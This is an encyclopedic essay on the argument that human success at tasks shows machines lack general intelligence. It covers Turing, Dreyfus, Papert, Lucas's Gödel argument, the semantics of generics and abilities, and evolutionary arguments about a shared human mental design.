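# Human success as evidence against machine ability: what "humans can do it" proves

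## The argument and its early history

People who doubt that machines are intelligent often point to a task that humans can do and machines cannot. They infer that humans have an ability that machines lack, and that no machine has general intelligence without it. General intelligence means ability across many kinds of task, including new ones, and a machine that had it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). This reasoning can be called the "argument from human success."

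In a typical exchange, someone asks a computer program for a sonnet and gets fourteen lines that neither scan nor make sense. A critic remarks that humans can write sonnets, so the program evidently lacks something that humans have. A defender answers that most people could not write a decent sonnet either. This is the parity reply, the argument that a machine's failure at a task does not set it below people if most people fail at the task too. Both speakers talk about "humans", but the critic is thinking of people who write sonnets and the defender of people who do not, and neither has explained why that group should be the standard.

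### The form of the argument

In numbered steps, with X for the task in question, the argument is this:

1. Some humans do X.
2. So X is an ability of humans in general.
3. No machine does X.
4. General intelligence requires X.
5. So machines lack general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from (3) and (4) alone, provided that a machine which does not do X also cannot do it. The steps about humans are there to make (4) believable. Humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence, so an ability they all share is a fair candidate for a requirement of general intelligence. An ability only a few of them have is a much weaker candidate, because requiring it would imply that most people lack general intelligence.

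Each step raises questions. Step (1) usually rests on the phrase "humans can do X", which may mean that one person did it once, that trained people do it reliably, or that nearly anyone could learn it. Step (2) depends on how far the success of some people is evidence about the rest, and on who counts as the rest. Step (3) rests on observed failures, so it matters when a failure shows a lack of ability, and whether it is fair to compare the whole human population with a single model. A 2026 comment in the journal *Nature* discussed whether (4) holds for things that only a few people achieve. Step (5) could be a claim about today's machines or about all possible machines, and evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the other.

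In these disputes, a capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, as opposed to what it did on one occasion. To measure and compare systems' capabilities, researchers commonly use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A machine's score means little by itself, so they compare it with a human baseline, the score that some humans obtained on the same tasks. Those humans represent a reference class, the group whose results serve as the standard, such as all adults, graduates, or leading experts. On a benchmark of sonnet writing, the same program might score far below published poets but comfortably above passers-by.

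### Turing's answers in 1950

Most of these difficulties were already visible in the first years of the digital computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a machine and a man and tries to tell which is which. The human player is just "a man", with no special gift. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying he never could write poetry. Turing does not reveal whether the witness is the man or the machine. The reply would not give a machine away, since many men would say the same.

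Turing went on to answer a group of objections he called arguments from various disabilities. The objector grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but says nobody will ever make one do X. The suggestions for X that Turing listed include being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He observed that the objectors usually offer no support for such claims. He guessed that they had seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly and each fit for one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this sample was much too small to justify extending (3) from familiar machines to all machines. He compared the reasoner to an English child who decides that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also thought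 many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage of the machines they had seen.

He answered some of the entries individually. He argued that people who say a machine cannot make mistakes confuse errors of functioning, in which some part breaks down, with errors of conclusion, in which the output is false. We should expect a machine that draws conclusions by induction to reach false ones occasionally.

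Originality was a harder case. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had no pretensions to originate anything. Turing took her to mean that what she knew of the machine gave her no reason to credit it with originality, which is different from having a reason to deny it. He also answered the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new. The objector took for granted that humans can, but Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed his teachers planted, or follow from well-known general principles.

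Turing pressed the same point against the mathematical objection. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. Turing had shown that any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them. Objectors took these results to show that machines have a disability that the human intellect does not. Turing's short answer was that the limits of any particular machine were established, but that the objectors had merely stated, "without any sort of proof", that no such limits apply to the human intellect.

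Turing did not dismiss the objection outright, because he thought people feel genuine superiority when they catch a machine out. But he gave that feeling little weight, since people often give wrong answers themselves. He also noted that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and another may be cleverer than the person.

With his remark about proof, Turing showed only that the objectors had not supported the human side of their comparison. He did not prove that the human intellect has the limits in question, so someone with independent evidence that it lacks them could revive the objection.

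In a 1949 lecture that Turing quoted, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until one could write a sonnet or compose a concerto out of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing addressed the demand for feelings but did not point out that most people have never composed a concerto.

### Dreyfus's case against the digital computer

Fifteen years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the case against machines at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to show the simple intelligence of children and sometimes animals, as in playing games, solving simple problems, reading sentences and recognising patterns. He complained that other philosophers instead discussed machines in terms of man's highest capacities.

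Dreyfus judged the field by the high standard its own researchers had set in their forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion and that one would discover and prove an important new theorem. In October 1960 a chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus wrote that, as of 1965, no program could play "even amateur chess".

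Dreyfus attributed the failures to a difference in how people and computers process information. He said that a human chess player first zeroes in on a promising part of the board and only then counts out the possible moves, whereas a program has to rely on counting out. He described three human forms of information processing that he believed no digital computer could have. Fringe consciousness lets people take account of things at the edge of their attention without examining them one by one. Essence/accident discrimination lets them tell what matters in a problem from what does not. Ambiguity tolerance lets them leave a meaning as vague as the situation permits. He thought that everyday activity depends on these forms throughout and that chess depends on them in practice, and he concluded that significant progress in such areas would require an entirely different sort of computer.

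Dreyfus illustrated fringe consciousness with a bet at the racetrack. Bettors can usually consider only the horse's age, jockey and past performance. He allowed that a machine restricted to the same facts might do fairly well, "perhaps better than an average handicapper" (someone who estimates the horses' chances). But there are always other facts that may decide a race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. He argued that a machine would never finish its calculations if it examined every such possibility, but that if it left some out it would "sometimes be incapable of performing as well as an intelligent human".

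Dreyfus saw Descartes as a forerunner. Descartes had held that machines might do many things as well as people, or better, but would certainly fail at others, because reason can be used in any situation while each part of a machine works only in a particular one.

### Papert and the superhuman human fallacy

The mathematician Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a memo for Project MAC, a computing laboratory at MIT, where Dreyfus also taught. Papert never finished the memo, and its tone is contemptuous throughout. Much of it concerns errors about programming, but one of its criticisms applies to the argument from human success in general.

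Papert observed that loose use of words like "infinite" lets people call their behaviour infinitely variable and claim to know an infinity of facts. The resulting description makes human beings seem more different from existing robots than they really are. He called this the superhuman human fallacy, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner later described a closely related habit, which he named anthropofabulation. Papert thought the fallacy did most damage when combined with an opposite mistake, in which laymen imagined programs to be far cruder than the ones people were already writing.

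Papert found the fallacy in Dreyfus's racetrack example. Dreyfus treats it as a weakness of the machine that it will sometimes judge a race worse than an intelligent human would. Papert replied that the same is true of any man who is not superhumanly quick-witted, well informed and objective. Dreyfus's claim is that some intelligent human will judge some race better than the machine does. The claim is still true if any real bettor takes the machine's place, so it cannot mark a difference between machines and people.

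Papert therefore accused Dreyfus of equivocation, of using "intelligence" in two senses within a single argument. According to Papert, when Dreyfus proves that digital machines cannot be intelligent, he means an infallible intelligence that overlooks nothing. Papert granted that no machine has this, but no human has it either. When Dreyfus turns the result against researchers, he means the ordinary intelligence that people know in themselves. A proof that machines cannot have the ordinary kind would matter a great deal, but Dreyfus had supplied none. In terms of the five steps, X changes meaning along the way. If X is judging every race correctly whatever the relevant facts may be, then (3) is true and (2) is false. If X is judging races about as well as people do, then (2) is true and (3) is unproven.

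Papert made a similar complaint about chess. Dreyfus had written that a human player can define "danger" as precisely as each decision requires, without removing every ambiguity, and that a digital computer by definition cannot. Papert replied that if this means the player is never mistaken about how much precision he needs, there is no reason to suppose that humans can do it. If it means the player makes a rough, partial definition that is good enough for the moment, he said, programmers know how to arrange that. In that case Dreyfus had committed what Papert called the unthinkable fallacy by declaring a procedure impossible because he could not think how a machine would carry it out.

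When Papert quotes the racetrack passage, he omits Dreyfus's concession about the average handicapper, which is good evidence that Dreyfus was not asking the machine to be infallible. One can read the passage as a claim about how people come by information. Nearly everyone, including poor handicappers, can see that the jockey's quarrel matters without already having "quarrels" on a list. Dreyfus held that a digital computer could use only what its programmer had made explicit. On this reading, X keeps the same meaning throughout and the charge of equivocation fails. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, side with Papert on most points but credit Dreyfus with a lasting insight into how much of human understanding is tacit and hard to formalise.

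The concession weakens Dreyfus's argument, however. If a machine with a handful of facts might beat the average handicapper, betting results don't show that the human ability makes ordinary people better at the task, and he would have to show it in some other way. For chess, he relied on transcripts of players thinking aloud. These are evidence of how people play, but they leave open whether a machine could play as well by another method. He partly admitted this when he wrote that only experiment could determine how far machines would get with greater speed and cleverer programs.

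### The game against Greenblatt's program

In 1967 Dreyfus played chess against Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Papert had arranged the game.

Neither player was strong. Chess for All Ages (2017), a chess blog, reprints a 1967 report on the program's first tournament, held in Massachusetts that January. The program scored half a point from five games and received a provisional rating of 1239 (Class D), and the reporter found its play "extremely erratic". According to Bill Wall's *MacHack Attack*, the half point came from a draw with a player rated 1412. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) records that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur. The Chess Programming Wiki reproduces a remark by Simon, who watched the game and enjoyed it as a cliffhanger between two "woodpushers", slang for poor players.

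The newsletter SIGART then printed the moves, with no comment except Dreyfus's own phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. He was right about that sentence, since in 1965 he was describing the programs that then existed. Papert noted the pun in "no program can", which may mean that no such program exists or that none could exist. But Dreyfus had also concluded in the paper, from the failures of existing programs, that digital computers were near the limit of what they could achieve, so it was reasonable to ask whether Greenblatt's program lay beyond that limit.

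Papert turned this question into a dilemma. If Dreyfus says that the program, which plays creditable tournament chess, is not a significant advance because it has not won the world championship, he is denying machines only exceptional skill. He then has no ground for calling researchers deluded if they hope for ordinary human competence. If he says that it is a significant advance and that he was mistaken about chess, the kind of evidence that misled him there may mislead him elsewhere. Simon's forecast weakens the first half of the dilemma, since Simon had promised a world champion and Dreyfus could fairly hold him to it. But it does not help Dreyfus with his more general claim about digital computers.

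Papert put the episode under the headings "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus", which together make a parity reply. He called it a debating point, and it is little more. A single game between weak players refutes the statement that no program can beat an amateur. Papert also used it, fairly, as a counter-example to the idea that people must play better because they are free to do things outside any program's repertoire. He dismissed the fact that some people were stronger than the program. That was acceptable for his purpose, but Dreyfus's defeat gave no evidence about whether programs would ever match those stronger players.

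Papert also chose a reference class. He suggested comparing people and computers that know about equally much, for example by matching a chess program against a beginner, or a theorem-proving program against a pupil in the second year of high school. He reported that the computer wins under these rules. The suggestion is reasonable because a program may play badly through ignorance rather than because it is a computer. But the rule also favours the machine, since the beginner may have taken up chess only last week and will do many other things besides. Papert himself conceded that a program that does just one thing well resembles an idiot savant more than an intelligent man.

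None of this showed what machines would be able to do, and Papert did not claim that it did. He wrote that he was disputing Dreyfus's reasons and did not care whether Dreyfus thought machines would play chess. He called resolving ambiguity in speech, vision and text a serious problem. He admitted that he could not show a machine recognizing a family resemblance between people who have no exactly similar trait in common, which was one of Dreyfus's main examples. He expected that a truly intelligent system would have to be large because it would need a great deal of knowledge. He also distinguished absolute limits on what any finite machine can do from limits of current theory, money and the number of talented people available, and he thought Dreyfus had mistaken obstacles of the second kind for an absolute limit.

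Later developments went against Dreyfus on several counts. Stager and Martinez point out that chess computers defeated the world champion and that machine translation became useful. Both used digital computers, which he had thought unsuitable. These results are evidence about his forecast, but the racetrack argument would have needed a single meaning for "intelligence" even if every one of those projects had failed.

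## What "humans can do it" means

The sentence "humans can do X" has no "all", "most" or "some" in it, so it leaves open how many humans the speaker has in mind. The word "can" is just as loose, since it may refer to what people are able to do this afternoon, after ten years of practice, or only in principle. People use the sentence to make at least five different claims:

- At least one: some human has done X.
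- Typical: an ordinary adult does X when the occasion arises.
- Training: any healthy human could do X after suitable training.
- Collective: humans have done X together, perhaps over generations.
- Idealised: a human could do X if he were free of some ordinary limit, such as a short life, a poor memory or a tendency to make slips.

The table applies these readings to four things that people say humans can do or have done.

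| Reading | Speak | Run a mile in four minutes | Land on the Moon | Discover relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | True | True | True, with help | True |
| Typical | True | False | False | False |
| Training | True | False | Many could serve as crew | False, though many could learn the theory |
| Collective | True | Does not fit | True | True in part |
| Idealised | True | Depends on the limit removed | Depends on the limit removed | Probably true |

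Speaking passes every test, provided that "healthy" is defined independently of language learning. If we call people unhealthy because they fail to learn a language, the training reading becomes true by definition and we learn nothing from it.

Running a four-minute mile is an individual feat. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and most adults could not do so however hard they trained. Four people who each run a quarter of a mile in a minute cover the distance together, but none of them has run a mile. An idealised runner who never tires could run a four-minute mile, but he could also run a two-minute one, so the idealised reading is largely uninformative until someone specifies which limits remain.

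Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. None of them could have got there without the engineers and factory workers of the Apollo programme, so if X is "reach the Moon unaided", only the collective reading is true. Discovering relativity depended on other people more than running the mile does, but less than reaching the Moon did. Albert Einstein published the special theory in 1905 and the general theory in 1915, but he relied on earlier physics and on a friend's help with the mathematics. Understanding relativity is a different X from discovering it, so the physics students who learn the theory every year don't show that any human could have discovered it with training.

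### Statements about a kind

Linguists and philosophers call sentences like "humans can speak" generics. A generic makes a general claim about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most", as Leslie explains in *Generics*. It does not specify how many members of the kind fit the claim. *Generic Generalizations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that "ravens are black" does not answer the question of how many ravens are black, whereas "all" or "most" would.

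*Generics* (Pelletier, 2009) separates generics that refer to a kind from those that characterise its members. "The dodo is extinct" refers to the kind, since no single bird can be extinct. "A tiger is striped" characterises tigers, and the sentence remains true even if a few tigers have no stripes.

"Humans landed on the Moon" is closer to the sentence about the dodo. *Introduction to Genericity* (Krifka, Pelletier and colleagues, 1995), the opening chapter of *The Generic Book*, discusses the sentence "Man set foot on the Moon". A few men did this, and the speaker credits it to mankind. The chapter calls this the avant-garde interpretation. Whether mankind gets the credit seems to depend on how much the deed matters to people, and hardly at all on how many could repeat it. For example, Joey Chestnut has eaten seventy hot dogs in ten minutes, but nobody credits that to mankind.

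People who hear that man set foot on the Moon know that very few people have been there. They may know much less about how many people can prove a new theorem, and "humans prove theorems" has the same grammar as "humans speak". So they can easily mistake a sentence that is true because of a few mathematicians for a description of people in general.

Some generics that characterise a kind are also true because of a minority. One of Leslie's examples is "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", though only a small fraction do. On her account, people accept such a sentence when the property is striking, often because it is dangerous, and the other members of the kind are disposed to have it too. An uninfected mosquito would carry the virus if it bit an infected bird. "Humans compose symphonies" is also true because of a minority, but whether everyone else has the disposition is disputed. The same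 sentence is about humanity if most people would compose symphonies given lessons and leisure, and only about composers if they would not.

### General and specific ability

Philosophers of ability distinguish between general and specific abilities, and "can" may refer to either. *Abilities* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks the specific ability but still has the general ability, because she has trained and has served many times before. The distinction also applies to groups. NASA flew its last Saturn V rocket in 1973, and for decades afterwards nobody had the specific ability to reach the Moon, although the engineers still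 knew how they had done it.

The training reading of "humans can" requires only that people could learn the task, which is less than a general ability. A healthy adult who has never held a racquet lacks even the general ability to serve well, though she could probably learn. A critic who says humans can do whatever untrained people could learn should also be ready to ask what a machine could do after more training.

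A single success is not enough for a general ability either. The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and cannot repeat it, because he lacks the ability. Alfred Mele allows that people are in one sense able to do whatever they actually do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. He calls this a simple ability and contrasts it with an intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. In a simplified version of Romy Jaster's account, a person has an ability to do X if she does X in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. A good golfer who misses one easy putt passes this test, unlike the darts player.

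Bannister passes as well, since he ran another mile in under four minutes later in 1954. Einstein is a harder case because nobody can discover relativity twice, so the relevant situations must involve comparable problems. He made other major discoveries, which suggests that relativity was no fluke, but he also spent about thirty years looking for a unified field theory without success. It is therefore less certain that at least one human can discover theories like relativity than that one discovered relativity, and the argument from human success depends on the less certain claim.

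The result also depends on which situations count as relevant. On an account that David Lewis introduced and the linguist Angelika Kratzer refined, "someone can do X" means that X is possible given certain facts, and the context settles which facts. Suppose someone has stolen Jane's bicycle. She can ride it given only her physique and stable skills, but not given the theft. The same idea explains much of the disagreement about what humans can do, including how two people who agree on every fact about human beings may still disagree about whether humans can write sonnets. People who have the typical reading in mind hold everyone's present training fixed, those who have the training reading in mind let it vary, and an idealiser lets lifespan and memory vary too.

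### Lucas's idealised mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the most famous argument that relies on an idealised human. Turing had complained that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that Gödel's theorem places on machines. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), Lucas tried to show that for any given machine, a mind can do something the machine cannot.

Lucas used "machine" to mean something with a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. Given enough time and paper, we could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. Whatever the machine can produce as true would then correspond to a theorem of a formal system. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a formula that means, in effect, "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula,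 the formula would be false and the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, which makes the formula true. The machine cannot produce it as true, but Lucas held that "any rational being could follow Goedel's argument" and see that it is.

An engineer could add the formula to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with its own unprovable formula. Even a machine with a routine for adding such formulas without end has a further formula that it cannot prove. Lucas compared the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, goes first and must present one definite machine. Lucas then looks for something that a mind can do and the machine cannot. He did not claim that minds are superior, and he granted that machines do much arithmetic far better than people. He called the question that machines cannot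 answer "rather niggling", but he thought one difference was enough to show that a machine and a mind are not the same.

Most people have never heard of Gödel's theorem, so Lucas cannot be relying on what typical adults do. In *Gödel's Theorem and Mechanism* (1969, reprinted 2003), Coder objected that the theorem proves at most that not all minds can be explained as machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he reasoned that many people cannot understand the theorem, so Lucas had shown only that a handful of competent logicians are not machines. Lucas replied that people who understand the theorem differ from everyone else only in being more obviously not machines.

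This answer is persuasive about people who could learn the proof. If a student cannot follow it in her first year but can in her third, the change presumably does not affect whether she is a machine. For people who could never learn it, the answer relies on the assumption that all human minds are alike in this respect. Gödel's theorem does not support that inference from some humans to humans in general.

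Trained logicians may not be able to win the game either. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that constructing a system's formula requires a solid understanding of how the system works, and a system that captured a whole human mind might be too complex for anyone to understand that well. Lucas accepted much of this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), first given as a talk in 1990. He wrote that we might have "neither the time nor the cleverness" to work out our own formula, but suggested that other mathematicians could help. A team would then be doing what Lucas had said any rational being could do. He replied that the truth of a mathematical formula does not depend on the testimony of whoever points it out, so a person with help would still be asserting it in his own right. But this assumes that the finished reasoning is short and simple enough for one person to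 follow, which is part of what Benacerraf questioned.

Lucas acknowledged that the contest is between an idealised mind and an idealised machine. David Boyer had objected that a person's total output is finite, so a machine could reproduce all of it once the person was dead. Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could still do. This is a good reply, since a recording of everything a chess player ever did could not play the next game. But it leaves open how much a living person could do with unlimited time. The statistician I. J. Good pressed this point by asking Lucas to prove that he personally could always go one better than the machine. Good added that such a proof could be used to design a machine that did the same.

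The idealised mind must also be consistent. Gödel's argument shows that the formula is true if the system is consistent, so a person can assert the formula outright only if he knows that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to model his own mind, he must know that he is consistent himself. Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case the theorem would not apply to them. Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but he called these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies" and compared them to a machine's occasional malfunctions. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas in standard logic an inconsistent system can prove anything.

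The physicist Roger Penrose, who revived the argument in 1989 and revised it in 1994, dealt with error in a similar way. He set aside mathematicians' correctable mistakes and counted only what they regard as unassailably true. Drew McDermott replied with the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which many competent mathematicians accepted until Percy Heawood found a flaw in it in 1890. Penrose can say that the proof was never unassailable, but then nobody can tell from mathematicians' confidence alone which of their beliefs belong to the idealised mind.

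### Whiteley's sentence

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's proof looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick", though he did not maintain that minds are machines. He replied with a sentence about Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he is inconsistent, because he is asserting something that he says he cannot consistently assert. If he remains consistent, he cannot assert it, and so it is true. Whiteley can assert this truth without difficulty, but nobody concludes that the two men have fundamentally different kinds of mind.

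Lucas could reply that Whiteley's sentence is less exact than Gödel's formula. Gödel's formula is a statement of arithmetic, and Gödel carefully expressed "provable in this system" in arithmetical terms. Whiteley's sentence contains the phrase "consistently assert", which has no comparably exact definition, and it is closer to the ancient paradox of the man who says that his own statement is untrue. Lucas thought that paradox, unlike Gödel's formula, could be dismissed as viciously circular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter argued along Whiteley's lines, and Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him.

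Even if Whiteley's sentence is defective, it shows that little follows when an outsider can assert something that an insider cannot. Lucas's argument requires that the human have no such blind spot. The human in his game, who is consistent, knows that he is, and can grasp the rules of any machine, may have none. No real person is known to meet this description, so the argument is open to Papert's charge that it compares machines with a superhuman human.

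### Cohen's appeal to kinds

Someone may still want to say that X belongs, as a human ability, to people who cannot do it even with training. The philosopher Carl Cohen made a claim of this form in ethics. In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research* (1986), he argued that only beings capable of moral judgment have rights, and that animals therefore have none. One objection is that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot make moral judgments either. Cohen replied that rights depend on the kind of being an individual is, rather than on that individual's own abilities. On his view, normal humans can reason morally, so humans who cannot still have rights because they belong to the same kind.

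Nathan Nobis objected in *Carl Cohen's "Kind" Arguments For Animal Rights and Against Human Rights* (2004) that every individual belongs to many kinds. Humans and dogs, for example, are both animals. If every member of a kind has rights when some members do, then dogs have rights because humans do. If instead no animal has rights because most animals lack moral judgment, then humans have none either. Nobis also compared Cohen's principle to a rule that passes a student who failed every test because her classmates are passing.

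A defender of Cohen could answer that "human" is a better choice than "animal" because biology explains why humans normally develop moral reasoning. The defender would still have to explain why an individual should receive what normal members of the kind have earned. There may be such a reason in the case of rights, since a community can decide to protect all its members, whatever their abilities, and many people think it should.

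Abilities are different, because nobody can confer one by deciding to. Cohen himself said that infants have rights even though they can't reason morally. So even if he is right about ethics, his argument does not show that a person who can't write a sonnet has the ability to write one because Shakespeare was human. If it did, a computer program that fails at a task would also have the ability to do it, because it belongs to the same kind as the programs that succeed.

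### Which readings support premise (2)

Premise (2) in the argument from human success is that X is an ability of humans in general. On the at-least-one reading, (2) only repeats premise (1), that some human does X, so it is true whenever (1) is. Read this way, it gives no support to premise (4), that general intelligence requires X, because everyone else might lack the ability. Crediting the deed to mankind, as people do with the Moon landing, adds no information about other humans.

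On the collective reading, (2) can be true of things no single person could do. But if X takes thousands of people, X cannot be a requirement that each person's intelligence meets. On the idealised reading, (2) is true of almost anything if the idealisation goes far enough. This reading supports (4) only when there is independent evidence that real people have the ability and that the idealisation merely removes interruptions and slips. In this sense, it is reasonable to say that a person who can add three-digit numbers could add hundred-digit ones, but Lucas needed a much stronger idealisation.

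Only the typical and training readings make (2) useful. If ordinary adults do X, or nearly all of them could learn to, then requiring X for general intelligence does not exclude most of humanity. Speech satisfies both readings, while running a four-minute mile and discovering relativity satisfy neither, so the parity reply is right about those two. But the reply usually relies only on what most people do now, which does not address the training reading. Most people cannot write a decent sonnet today, but many might be able to after a year of lessons. A critic who relies on that possibility needs evidence about people who have not had the lessons, and the existence of good poets provides little of it at best.

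## From some people to people in general

A critic who says that humans can do X usually has some successful people in mind and assumes that everyone else is like them in the relevant way. Evolutionary biology offers a serious reason to assume this, but that reason supports a conclusion about the design of the human mind, and success at a difficult task also depends on other things.

### The argument from shared design

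Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, asked how human nature can be universal when every person is genetically unique. Both helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains mental mechanisms by the problems they solved for our ancestors. Their answer concerns adaptations, which are traits that spread because they helped the individuals who had them, or their relatives, to reproduce.

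A complex adaptation has many parts that depend on one another, and an organism needs many genes to build it. A woman's reproductive organs, for example, require the coordinated action of thousands of genes. Tooby and Cosmides expected most mental mechanisms to be highly complex too, partly because artificial intelligence researchers had found it hard to program even simple tasks, such as moving half a dozen blocks.

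Sexual reproduction makes it very unlikely that only a few people have such a mechanism. Each parent passes on a random half of his or her genes, so a set of genes that came together in one person soon scatters among the descendants. In the blog post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined an adaptation with six interdependent parts, each requiring one gene. If a tenth of the population had each gene independently of the others, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six. Natural selection could have almost no effect on such a rare combination. Even if 90 per cent of people had each gene, only about one person in 200 would have the full set for a mechanism that needed fifty.

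Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve gene by gene. If gene B helps only people who also have gene A, B has little advantage until A is common. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that B could spread when only a fifth of the population had A, if B did no harm to the rest, because selection for B would only be five times weaker. This seems right about how an adaptation begins. But if its genes stayed that rare, few people would have the complete mechanism.

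Selection also tends to remove differences, since a better variant of a gene spreads until everyone has it. Tooby and Cosmides illustrated this with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between individuals. Our genes cause us to have two legs, but the heritability of having two legs is about zero because virtually everyone is born with them. When a trait is highly heritable, the differences between people in that trait are therefore unlikely to be complex adaptations.

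The remaining variation is mostly in degree. Stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity, but they all have the same basic design. Similarly, some people may inherit a shorter temper, but everyone has the same mechanism for aggression. Yudkowsky compared this to birds, which may have smoother or rougher feathers but all have wings. He concluded that Einstein must have had "very nearly the same brain design as a village idiot", unless a mutation had disabled part of the latter's brain.

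Tooby and Cosmides allowed for exceptions. A single gene can be an adaptation by itself, like the gene that lets some adults digest milk. It can also switch between two complex designs. Men and women both carry nearly all the genes for building either sex, and a gene on the Y chromosome determines which set becomes active. Selection can also preserve a variant that is more useful the rarer it is, as when predators overlook prey of an unusual colour.

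Yudkowsky allowed only for differences between the sexes, and commenters complained that he had ignored this last kind of selection, which might maintain several personality types in one population. Tooby and Cosmides had already considered such types and thought they could exist, but only if a genetic switch or a person's circumstances selected among programs that everyone carries. Nobody has found the switch needed to support a claim that mathematicians have a complex mental mechanism that other people lack.

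The argument for universality does not require the mind to consist largely of specialised mechanisms for separate tasks, which is another claim of evolutionary psychology and one that many philosophers and psychologists reject. If people instead learn most things with one general mechanism, that mechanism is presumably complex too, so the same reasoning implies that nearly everyone has it.

### What shared design leaves open

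People with the same mental machinery cannot necessarily achieve the same things. Tooby and Cosmides themselves said that talents, verbal skills and memory vary from person to person. They compared the effect of genetic variety to that of scattering 10,000 microscopic lesions, and a few larger ones, at random through initially identical brains.

A difference of degree can decide who succeeds when a task has a threshold. If an ability follows a bell curve and a task requires a level four standard deviations above the average, only about one person in 30,000 will succeed, although everyone has the same machinery. Success can also be rare when a task requires several milder advantages at once. If it requires being in the top tenth of the population for each of three unrelated traits, one person in a thousand qualifies. Yudkowsky used this kind of multiplication to show that rare machinery is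 improbable, but it also explains why we should expect some achievements to be rare. He suggested that Einstein may have had a dozen fairly common advantages that happened to work well together, and that each of his children would have inherited about half of them.

Sotala (2010) made a related objection on the same website in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, drawing on a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending. Cochran and Harpending accepted that humans have probably had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but argued that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. How far this has happened to the human mind is disputed. Even if they are right, the case for shared complex machinery still stands, but it doesn't show that people are roughly equal in ability.

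People also differ in how much they gain from training. In 2007 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli published a survey of chess players in Argentina. Practice clearly helped, but one player reached master level after about 3,000 hours while another needed more than 23,000, and some practised for even longer without becoming masters.

People also depend on what earlier generations have worked out. Archimedes, one of the most able mathematicians in history, could not have solved many problems that first-year calculus students now solve, because nobody had yet developed the methods. This fits Tooby and Cosmides's distinction between an innate psychology, which people share, and a manifest psychology, which differs with circumstances. On their account, everyone has a mechanism for sexual jealousy, but someone who has never been in a situation that activates it will never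 have felt jealous.

### Reading, pitch, calculation and mathematics

Until recently most people could not read, though nearly everyone can learn to. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so humans have not had time to evolve complex machinery for it. By common estimates, about one adult in eight could read and write in 1820, and about seven in eight can today. The human genome barely changed in those two centuries, but many more children went to school.

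In 1820 most people could not read, so the parity reply would have been true of reading, even though most people were capable of learning. The existence of some readers did not prove that most people could learn, because those readers might have been unusually clever. Better evidence came from places that had tried to teach everybody. A Swedish church law of 1686 required the whole population to learn to read, and by 1820 nearly all Swedish adults could.

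Absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, looks much more like a rare gift. A common estimate for Europe and North America is one person in 10,000, though it rests on little evidence. In a 2006 report, Diana Deutsch and colleagues described tests of students at two conservatories. Among those who had started music lessons at four or five, about 60 per cent of the students in Beijing had absolute pitch, compared with about 14 per cent of the students in Rochester, New York, who did not speak a tone language. In tone languages such as Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable affects its meaning, and Deutsch suggested that learning one in infancy helps people develop absolute pitch. The two groups may also have differed genetically.

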